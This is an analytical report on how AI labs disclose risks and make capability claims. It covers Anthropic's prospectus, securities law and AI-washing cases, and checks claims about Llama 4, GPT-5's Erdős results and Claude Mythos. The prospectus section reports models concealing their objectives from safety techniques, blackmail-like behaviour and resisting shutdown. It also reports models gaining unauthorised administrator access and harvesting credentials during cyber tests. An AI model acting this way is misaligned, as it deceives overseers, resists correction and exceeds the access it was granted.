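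Few AI labs have had to publish a prospectus so far. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares in June 2026. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and published its prospectus on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November and opened at $111.50, above the $83 offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). OpenAI has also submitted a confidential draft, but it said in June that it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In late October, Parekh expected it to list in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*). OpenAI's risk factors are therefore still confidential.

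The US securities regulator, the SEC, reviews a prospectus before the securities are sold but does not vouch for it, and companies stay honest mainly because of the threat of a lawsuit. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

### Why companies warn of everything and promise little

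Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses if a prospectus misstates a material fact or misleads them by leaving one out. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company has almost no defence.

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). If the price fell to $60 and investors showed that the prospectus had hidden something important, they could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion across the whole offering. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else had caused part of the fall. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day could also claim no more than $23 a share, because the law measures the loss from the offer price.

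Investors have no similar claim over a warning that turns out to be unnecessary, so a careful lawyer will include almost any risk. Disclosing a risk may also help the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

Warnings can also create legal risk for a company, though. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Someone harmed by a model could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic knew of the danger.

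A company also cannot safely describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Alphabet for allegedly warning of possible security failures without mentioning one it had already found in its social network, Google+. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. The ruling gives a lab a strong reason to disclose known incidents when it warns about incidents of that type.

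A 1995 law created a "safe harbour" that blocks many private lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong. A company qualifies if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that it knew the forecast was false. The law excludes initial public offerings and companies that do not yet file regular reports, so it did not protect Anthropic's prospectus. Courts can still excuse forecasts that carry specific warnings, under a narrower doctrine of their own.

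Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the safe harbour for most of its forecasts. If its predictions become bolder in 2027, the change in legal protection may be one reason, and any growing need for money may be another.

Courts also tend to dismiss claims over statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Amodei's "age of miracles" is probably one of these. The law therefore discourages precise promises more than grand, vague ones, which makes a lab's record harder to check.

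In economic theory, a lab that needs money should be most tempted to exaggerate just before it sells shares, but that is also when the law is strictest. Exaggeration is therefore more likely to appear in private fundraising, interviews and figures leaked to the press than in the prospectus.

### Cases against companies that exaggerated their AI

The SEC has repeatedly warned companies about "AI-washing", or making misleading claims about their AI. In March 2024 it settled its first such cases, against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI that picked investments, when it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

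In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the great majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's poor finances and cooperation.

Private companies can face charges too. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of the shopping app nate of misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. He had told them that AI completed the purchases, but prosecutors alleged that contractors did the work by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

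All of these cases concerned what a product could do at the time, which investigators could check against the company's own records. None concerned a forecast, a safety claim or a leading lab. A lab would run a risk similar to Presto's if it said its model had passed a test that the model had failed. It probably wouldn't run that risk by wrongly predicting superhuman AI by 2028, unless its managers had privately stopped believing the prediction.

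### What Anthropic warned investors about

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the risk factors in technology companies' prospectuses. Anthropic's section is the longest, at about 69,800 words, or about 29% of the document. Meta's had 15,600 words. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, had 50,400, although its products aren't generally seen as a threat to humanity. Anthropic's section is only 38% longer than Quantinuum's, so much of its length probably reflects current legal practice.

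In its S-1, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company says that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also describes how people could use AI for cyberattacks or biological harm, and how AI could concentrate wealth and power.

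Several warnings concern Anthropic's ability to control its own models. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Anthropic says it may therefore become less able to measure how well they are aligned (how far they pursue the goals their developers intend). The models also write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the research meant to detect misalignment.

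Some of the passages describe events that have already happened. AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, Mills recounts, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

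In the passage most relevant to commercial pressure, Anthropic says its success depends heavily on having the best models and acknowledges that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. However, it attributes this danger to its need for leading models, which it would have even if it owed nothing for computing.

The prospectus discusses those bills separately and clearly explains how the contracts could hurt shareholders. Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its need for compute in the past, and warns that overestimating it would leave the company paying for idle equipment. Missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements, which could force it to repay debts early and cut off its access to compute. The research on airlines and factories suggests that a company in this kind of cash crisis would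 spend less on safety.

Anthropic says that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". If so, Anthropic would have to pay the uninsured losses up to the limit of its own resources, and the victims would bear the rest.

### The cost of speaking up about safety

Anthropic also presents its safety positions as a financial risk. It says they could expose the company to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and visa decisions. Anthropic says it still expects to keep speaking out about AI policy.

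The US government has already penalized Anthropic for one such position. The company refused to allow the US military all lawful uses of its models, because those would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and it warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, Nolan reports.

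Anthropic gave up government business in the same year it signed its largest computing contracts. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the thesis, that a lab with large bills does whatever brings in revenue. But the dispute was about how a customer could use the models, so it is only weak evidence of whether Anthropic would publish a bad test result.

Anthropic's ownership structure may also protect it from shareholders who want it to take more risks. Its founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. A trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can generally choose a majority of the board. But public shareholders can still sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

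### The threshold Anthropic "may imminently meet"

A week after the version of 26 October, Anthropic added a warning about "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its own safety framework. It wrote that "internal estimates and expectations for future models" indicated that it might soon meet this threshold. Rijo explains that meeting it would trigger extra safety rules.

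Anthropic's safety publications had already given some warning of this. In February 2026, it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. The prospectus goes further, stating that the company expects to cross a threshold.

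It is less clear why Anthropic added the sentence when it did. Companies usually file a first amendment to answer the SEC's comments or update their accounts, and Rijo thinks Anthropic was updating its accounts. Anthropic may have revised its estimates in October, or its lawyers may have decided that investors needed to know. The SEC publishes its correspondence about a prospectus at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which here means mid-December at the earliest. Those letters should show whether the SEC asked for the change.

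Investors may also welcome the sentence, because it describes Anthropic's business plan succeeding. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first version, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic says it will lose to competitors if it fails to do this. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was willing to disappoint investors to be open.

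### Unusual candour, or a danger played down

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz reached nearly the opposite conclusion two days later. He argued that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. On this reading, Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

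The two readings use different standards. Anthropic is plainly more open about extreme risks than other companies are in their filings, but some of its staff have been much blunter. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI. He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%. An investor who read only that AI "could" pose existential risks might reasonably assume the company thought the chance was tiny.

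Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question, before the filing, of how the lawyers would handle such a risk. The lawyers had good reasons to be vague. Hubinger's estimate was his own, and other employees may disagree with it. A company that put 10% in its prospectus would also have to defend the figure in court, and nobody has a reliable method for calculating it. Materiality offers little guidance either. Although the risk of human extinction is a very good reason to regulate AI, extinction would destroy every other investment as well, so the risk gives investors little reason to choose one share over another.

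Lawyers would have softened the language at any company going public, with or without large computing contracts. So even if Mowshowitz is right about the tone, the commitments may have had little effect on it.

The State of AI makes a related argument, that talk of extinction had little downside for Anthropic before it went public and helped to set it apart from competitors. The prospectus partly tests this. If the talk had been only marketing, Anthropic would have had a reason to drop it once money and legal liability were involved, but it kept the warnings in. They don't seem to have put off many buyers, though, since the shares sold above the planned price range and then rose by a third at the opening. Keeping them is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was acting on principle.

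Admissions that appeal to no audience are better evidence. Anthropic's statement that it may become worse at measuring alignment is one example, because it worries regulators and careful customers without making the models sound more useful. Another is its admission that it misjudged its need for compute.

Some critics also accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which were missing from the first version of its filing. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, and expected the results in the next amendment. They appeared a week later and showed an operating loss.

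The prospectus is weakest on harm to the public. Chakravorti complains that it covers the financial risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. It mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills. Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms and wants companies to file a separate statement of public risks, so his criticism supports his own project. It is still fair, but it applies mainly to securities law, which does not require companies to disclose this information.

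### Companies for which AI is only part of the business

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have each made total spending commitments larger than Anthropic's or nearly as large, but the AI warnings in their annual reports are much more ordinary. In its report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft warned that training methods may be flawed, that data may be biased, and that poor practices by Microsoft or others could harm people or society. In January 2026, Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, to make the model follow them.

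Allmendinger and colleagues use Alphabet to show what such warnings cover. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Both before and after the chatbot incident, Alphabet's risk factors covered the kind of harm the chatbot caused but not the harm to the news outlets.

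The size of these companies affects what they must disclose, so their filings alone don't show that they are less honest than Anthropic. To judge whether an item is material, auditors often start by asking whether it exceeds 5% of profit, although the SEC warns them not to rely on that figure alone. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so by this rule an AI failure would have to cost around $5 billion before it was clearly material. The same failure could be a crisis for a company that sold only AI. A lab inside a very large company can therefore have serious problems that its parent has no duty to report.

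This also applies to xAI, whose results are reported to investors as part of SpaceX, along with the rocket and satellite businesses. SpaceX's prospectus is more useful on contracts, since it gives the same 90-day notice period for the computing deal with Anthropic as Anthropic's draft does. When two companies are both liable for what they say about the same agreement, outsiders can check one account against the other, but they can't do this for what either company says about the safety of its models.

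### What thousands of filings disclose

American companies increasingly warn investors about AI. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI.

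Most of these warnings gave little detail. Companies that included any averaged only a few sentences on the subject, and in a close reading of 50 companies' reports, legal and competitive risks were the most common themes. Many of the warnings were generic or did not explain what the company was doing about the risk. Of all companies, 26% mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Some of them may fear competitors that use AI, but the same pattern would also appear if lawyers added a paragraph on any topic in the news.

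Investors learn less from risk warnings that are routine. Allmendinger and colleagues describe earlier cybersecurity research, which found that companies that disclosed the risk of a breach were more likely to suffer one later. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to warn of breaches whether or not they were especially exposed.

In their own study, the researchers examined whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI involved. A language model sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and its labels closely matched a human's on samples of 100. The researchers had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents. The table shows how many of these incidents matched a type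 of risk the company had disclosed.

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in the next filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed in the next filing | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose either before or after the incident. Only about 5% of incidents led a company to disclose a new type of risk, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of them.

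Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which AI makes errors or someone attacks it, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as damage to news media, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies lose customers and face lawsuits over faulty products, but they usually suffer no loss from damage to public debate. In Tsoy's economic model, spending on safety follows the same pattern.

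The 50% figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It fell to 42% when they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% when they accepted a warning about any AI harm. The 50% figure may also understate the lack of disclosure, because nearly half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. But failing to disclose a risk doesn't necessarily break the law, and many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors.

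In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond securities filings, searching companies' annual reports, websites and policy documents for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. Their sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model did the first sorting, and people checked every classification. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

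They also compared the results with the judgments of 272 experts on AI risk. Almost no company acknowledged several of the risks the experts considered most severe, including the concentration of power and competitors racing ahead at the expense of safety. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The group is small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be an accident. Discrimination is already illegal in many countries, so companies can expect penalties for it, while no comparable law penalizes them for a misaligned model that has not yet hurt anyone.

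The study's sample includes only companies that were listed in December 2025, so it leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges the risks of misalignment, concentration of power, and capabilities outrunning safety measures. By the study's standard, it is far more open than almost any other large company. This counts against the idea that large commitments make companies quiet about danger, because Anthropic's are unusually large for its revenue. But Anthropic is only one company, and its founders were worried about these risks long before it made those commitments.

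None of the three studies tests whether financial pressure changes what companies disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues have published their data, so another researcher could add each company's debt, cash flow and purchase commitments. If companies short of cash omitted more of the risks that later caused harm, that would be much better evidence for the thesis than any single prospectus.

Disclosure rules could also change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after the government made them disclose emissions in their annual reports. American mines also became safer when their owners had to tell investors about injuries. Both rules required companies to publish figures in a common format, whereas current rules on AI require only a description of risks, which doesn't have to include any figures.

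### Revenue that depends on who is counting

AI companies rely heavily on run-rate revenue, which is easier to exaggerate because it has no standard definition. It is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so a company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $5 billion over the past year. Run rate is a reasonable guide to the current size of a fast-growing company. But it also rests on the assumption that customers will keep spending at the same rate, which is bold when most of them can leave at any time.

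In Anthropic's accounts, third-quarter revenue was running at $67.8 billion a year, about twice the actual revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. According to Rijo, the space for Anthropic's own "Run-Rate Revenue" at the end of October was still blank in the 2 November version of the prospectus.

Two definitions of OpenAI's annualised revenue produced very different figures. In September 2026 the press widely reported that it had reached $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the true figure was $20 billion lower. Sources said the higher number had been adjusted to include the full value of sales made through partners. By the end of November, according to the Wall Street Journal, annualised revenue was still about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter.

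| Way of measuring OpenAI's revenue | Annual figure |
|---|---|
| Annualised, with partners' sales counted in full | $70bn |
| Annualised, without that adjustment | About $50bn |
| Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four | About $40bn |

Suppose a business pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps $80 and passes on $20. The lab could report revenue of $100 and a cost of $80, or revenue of $20. Its profit is the same either way, but its reported revenue is five times larger under the first method. American accounting rules allow the larger figure only if the lab controls the service before the customer receives it. Otherwise, the lab must report only its own share. Two labs with different contracts can therefore correctly use different methods.

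The adjustment to OpenAI's figure has an innocent explanation. Anthropic counts its sales through partners in full, so an investor comparing the two labs would need to count OpenAI's the same way. But the $70 billion figure circulated without this explanation, and many readers must have taken it for OpenAI's ordinary revenue. It made the company look 40% larger than the unadjusted figure did.

This fits the idea that companies shift their exaggeration to settings where the law is weaker. OpenAI expects to burn far more cash than Anthropic before 2030, and the press circulated the flattering figure while OpenAI's prospectus was still confidential. But we cannot conclude from one case that a need for money led to the figure, since an honest attempt to match a competitor's accounting would have produced the same number.

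OpenAI will have to choose a definition of the figure and publish it in a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. In 2020 the SEC told companies that use measures of this kind in their filings to define them clearly, explain how they calculate them and disclose any change in method. With the prospectus, investors will be able to compare the figure with audited revenue.

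## Capability claims checked against later results

Nobody audits an AI lab's claims about its models the way auditors check a listed company's revenue, but outsiders can compare many of those claims with later results. Two of the best-known claims of 2025 were wrong, while the boldest claims of 2026 have mostly held up.

### How to score a claim

A fair test needs a specific, dated claim and a measurement the lab does not control. Researchers were able to test the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, but they could not test Amodei's "age of miracles" this way.

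The scorer also has to count misses in both directions. Because the technology is unpredictable, a lab that makes honest forecasts will sometimes promise too much and sometimes too little, but if it has no bias, its misses should split about evenly. Eight or more out of ten misses would be overstatements by chance only about 5% of the time, so eight would suggest bias, while six would be very weak evidence of it. To link a bias to money, the scorer would have to compare a lab's claims from just before it raised money with its claims at other times.

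Famous cases help show which kinds of claim go wrong, but they cannot provide that count, because people remember the claims that failed badly or came true spectacularly.

### Two claims that failed

On 5 April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it second. Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, as its announcement mentioned. The version that people could download was different, and it came 32nd when the site tested it.

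The site's rules allowed this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many private versions and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was not necessarily the one the public could use.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions take the test and luck varies their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high, on average.

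Most of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard. The site's organisers disputed some of the findings. But the gap between 2nd and 32nd place does not depend on the paper.

Meta's infrastructure bills are unlikely to explain this, because it was one of the world's most profitable companies and did not need to raise money from investors. Competition is a better explanation, since the Chinese lab DeepSeek had embarrassed American labs with a cheap, capable model less than three months earlier.

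The other failed claim came from OpenAI, which did need money. In October 2025, while the company was signing some of its largest computing contracts, its vice-president Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected the claim. Bloom explained that he marked a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

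Carelessness explains this better than a plan to impress investors, because any mathematician could check the claim and Bloom quickly did. Searching the literature well is useful, though much less impressive than solving open problems.

Results published soon after the episode showed that AI could solve such problems after all. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August.

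### Mathematical claims that held up

OpenAI also made its mathematical claims easier to check during 2026. In February, it submitted answers to a set of research problems called First Proof and admitted that people had selected some of them as the best of a few attempts. In August, it published formal proofs with its ten results so that a program called Lean could check every logical step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they do not have to follow the proof to know that it is right. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI still had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

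In October OpenAI supplied that number with a much larger release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore published results for about one problem in eleven. The rate for complete solutions is lower, because some of the results are partial.

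About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*), and some did. The day after releasing the papers, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 more, so 17 papers, or 2.4% of the total, were withdrawn or revised. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors.

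The release included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most important open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a class called NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, but said it "invents a completely new bizarre code". She had hoped to prove the conjecture herself, so she had little reason to flatter OpenAI.

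Another October result was a faster way to multiply large matrices, which are grids of numbers. It takes time proportional to n^(9/4) for n-by-n matrices. In November OpenAI proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. Aaronson was astonished because he had expected any proof of this kind to be nearly as hard as the most famous open problem in the field.

Sceptics made a larger mistake, which a count of only the labs' mistakes would miss. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) endorsed the view that AI cannot create anything, only remix what people have already made. Moshkovitz's description of the proof is hard to reconcile with that view.

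Economic theory would predict exaggeration in the October release, because OpenAI had submitted a draft prospectus and expected to burn a great deal more cash. Its claims were nevertheless specific, mostly correct and unusually easy to check. But a lab can give a misleading impression with true claims by choosing the subject in which its models are strongest. Mathematics suits AI well because a computer can check a model's proofs and give it feedback. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence that the same model could run a company's accounts or manage its staff.

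### Forecasts about software engineers

Forecasts about jobs are harder to score because forecasters rarely define what they are predicting. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, programmers at most companies were still writing much of their own code. Amodei has since said the forecast came true in much of Anthropic, but he had not limited it to Anthropic, so the forecast counts as an overstatement.

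In January 2026, he went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. The twelve-month deadline falls in late January 2027, so it is too early for a final judgment on the prediction.

"Most" looks roughly right for writing code, at least in the leading labs. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code, and AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "All" looks wrong, because software engineers also decide what to build, review each other's work and maintain old programs. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Ng described engineers who worked partly as product managers and designers because coding agents had made programming much faster, according to the newsletter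 *Anthropic’s claims for Claude Mythos raise questions*.

In Anthropic's own search for security flaws, much of the work still waits for people. By 2 November 2026 its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's public dashboard. Outside experts had reviewed 6,376 of these, and the software's maintainers had patched 629. The delay does not prove that AI could not do more, since some of it comes from caution about trusting AI and some from volunteers' limited time, but Amodei's forecast was about the work AI would actually be doing.

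He also said only that this "might" happen. If he had given a probability, such as 60%, a scorer could check whether about six in ten of his forecasts at that level came true. Without a number, he can always say that he was describing a possibility.

The timing of these forecasts is weak evidence about his motives. Anthropic announced funding rounds in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026, so almost anything he said in that period came within a few months of one. The same problem affects any comparison of a lab's claims before and after it raises money.

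### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected companies and open-source developers use the model to repair their software before criminals had anything similar. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws the software's developers did not know about) in every major operating system and web browser.

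Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a computer remotely. In another test, the researchers asked two models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also reported that after several thousand scans of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, Mythos could not turn any of the flaws it found there into a working remote attack.

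More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It estimated how many were serious from 198 reports that security contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the rest were similar, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

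According to *Anthropic’s claims for Claude Mythos raise questions*, the technology site Tom's Hardware called this claim overstated because it rested on only 198 cases, many of which involved old software or flaws that would be impractical to exploit. The small number is the weaker part of the objection, since a random sample of 198 would give a margin of error of about four percentage points whether it came from two thousand reports or twenty thousand. The more serious problems were that Anthropic was paying the reviewers and had sent them the reports it considered most severe.

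### What later checks found

In May, Anthropic reported less favorable results. People had by then assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, with outside security firms doing nearly all of the assessments. Of these findings, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. The 62.4% does not measure quite the same thing as the 89% in April, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic now expected about 3,900 serious flaws among the 6,202 findings that Mythos had rated as serious, which still supported the claim of "thousands".

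| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws reported by the models | Reviewed by people | Share of reviewed flaws that were real | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | "Thousands" | 198 | Not stated | Under 1% |
| May | 23,019 | 1,752, all rated high or critical | 90.6% | Few |
| About September | 26,153 | Not stated | 91.4% | 202 or 421 |
| November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 94.2% | 629 |

The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found, so they are not a score for Mythos alone.

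The September row has two figures for patches because Anthropic's published records disagreed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Garrity still considers AI very valuable for finding such flaws.

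He also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. At least 44% of Claude's high or critical ratings were therefore too high by the maintainers' standards. Maintainers may prefer not to call their own software dangerous, but they also know best which parts of it an attacker can reach.

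Mythos produced modest results on curl, a well-tested tool for transferring data that billions of devices use. According to Garrity's summary, three of its five findings were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, stressed in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) that the vulnerability was "singular". Many flaws remained to be found, and in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) he announced fixes for 22 more in the October release.

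Mozilla had the opposite experience with Firefox. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, compared with 22 from its earlier work with Opus 4.6, according to a statement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* (The Next Web) reports that Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found any of them. This is the best evidence for the April claims, because Mozilla had to write and ship the fixes itself and gained nothing by fixing flaws that did not exist.

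The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

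A month later, a newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved attack in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had underestimated how fast models were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that their cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend (The Decoder, 2026, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*).

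These tests answer part of a complaint by the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote in June that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The institute's results show that it was ahead at carrying out attacks, a related but different skill. Schneier's objection that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it was better founded.

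Anthropic had offered a partial remedy. For each secret finding, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full report. Anyone who later sees the report can recompute the code, and if the codes match, Anthropic cannot have changed the report since publishing the hash. The ledger had 7,349 entries by November. A hash does not show that a flaw is serious or even real, though, and by about September Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than the 202 the ledger listed as fixed.

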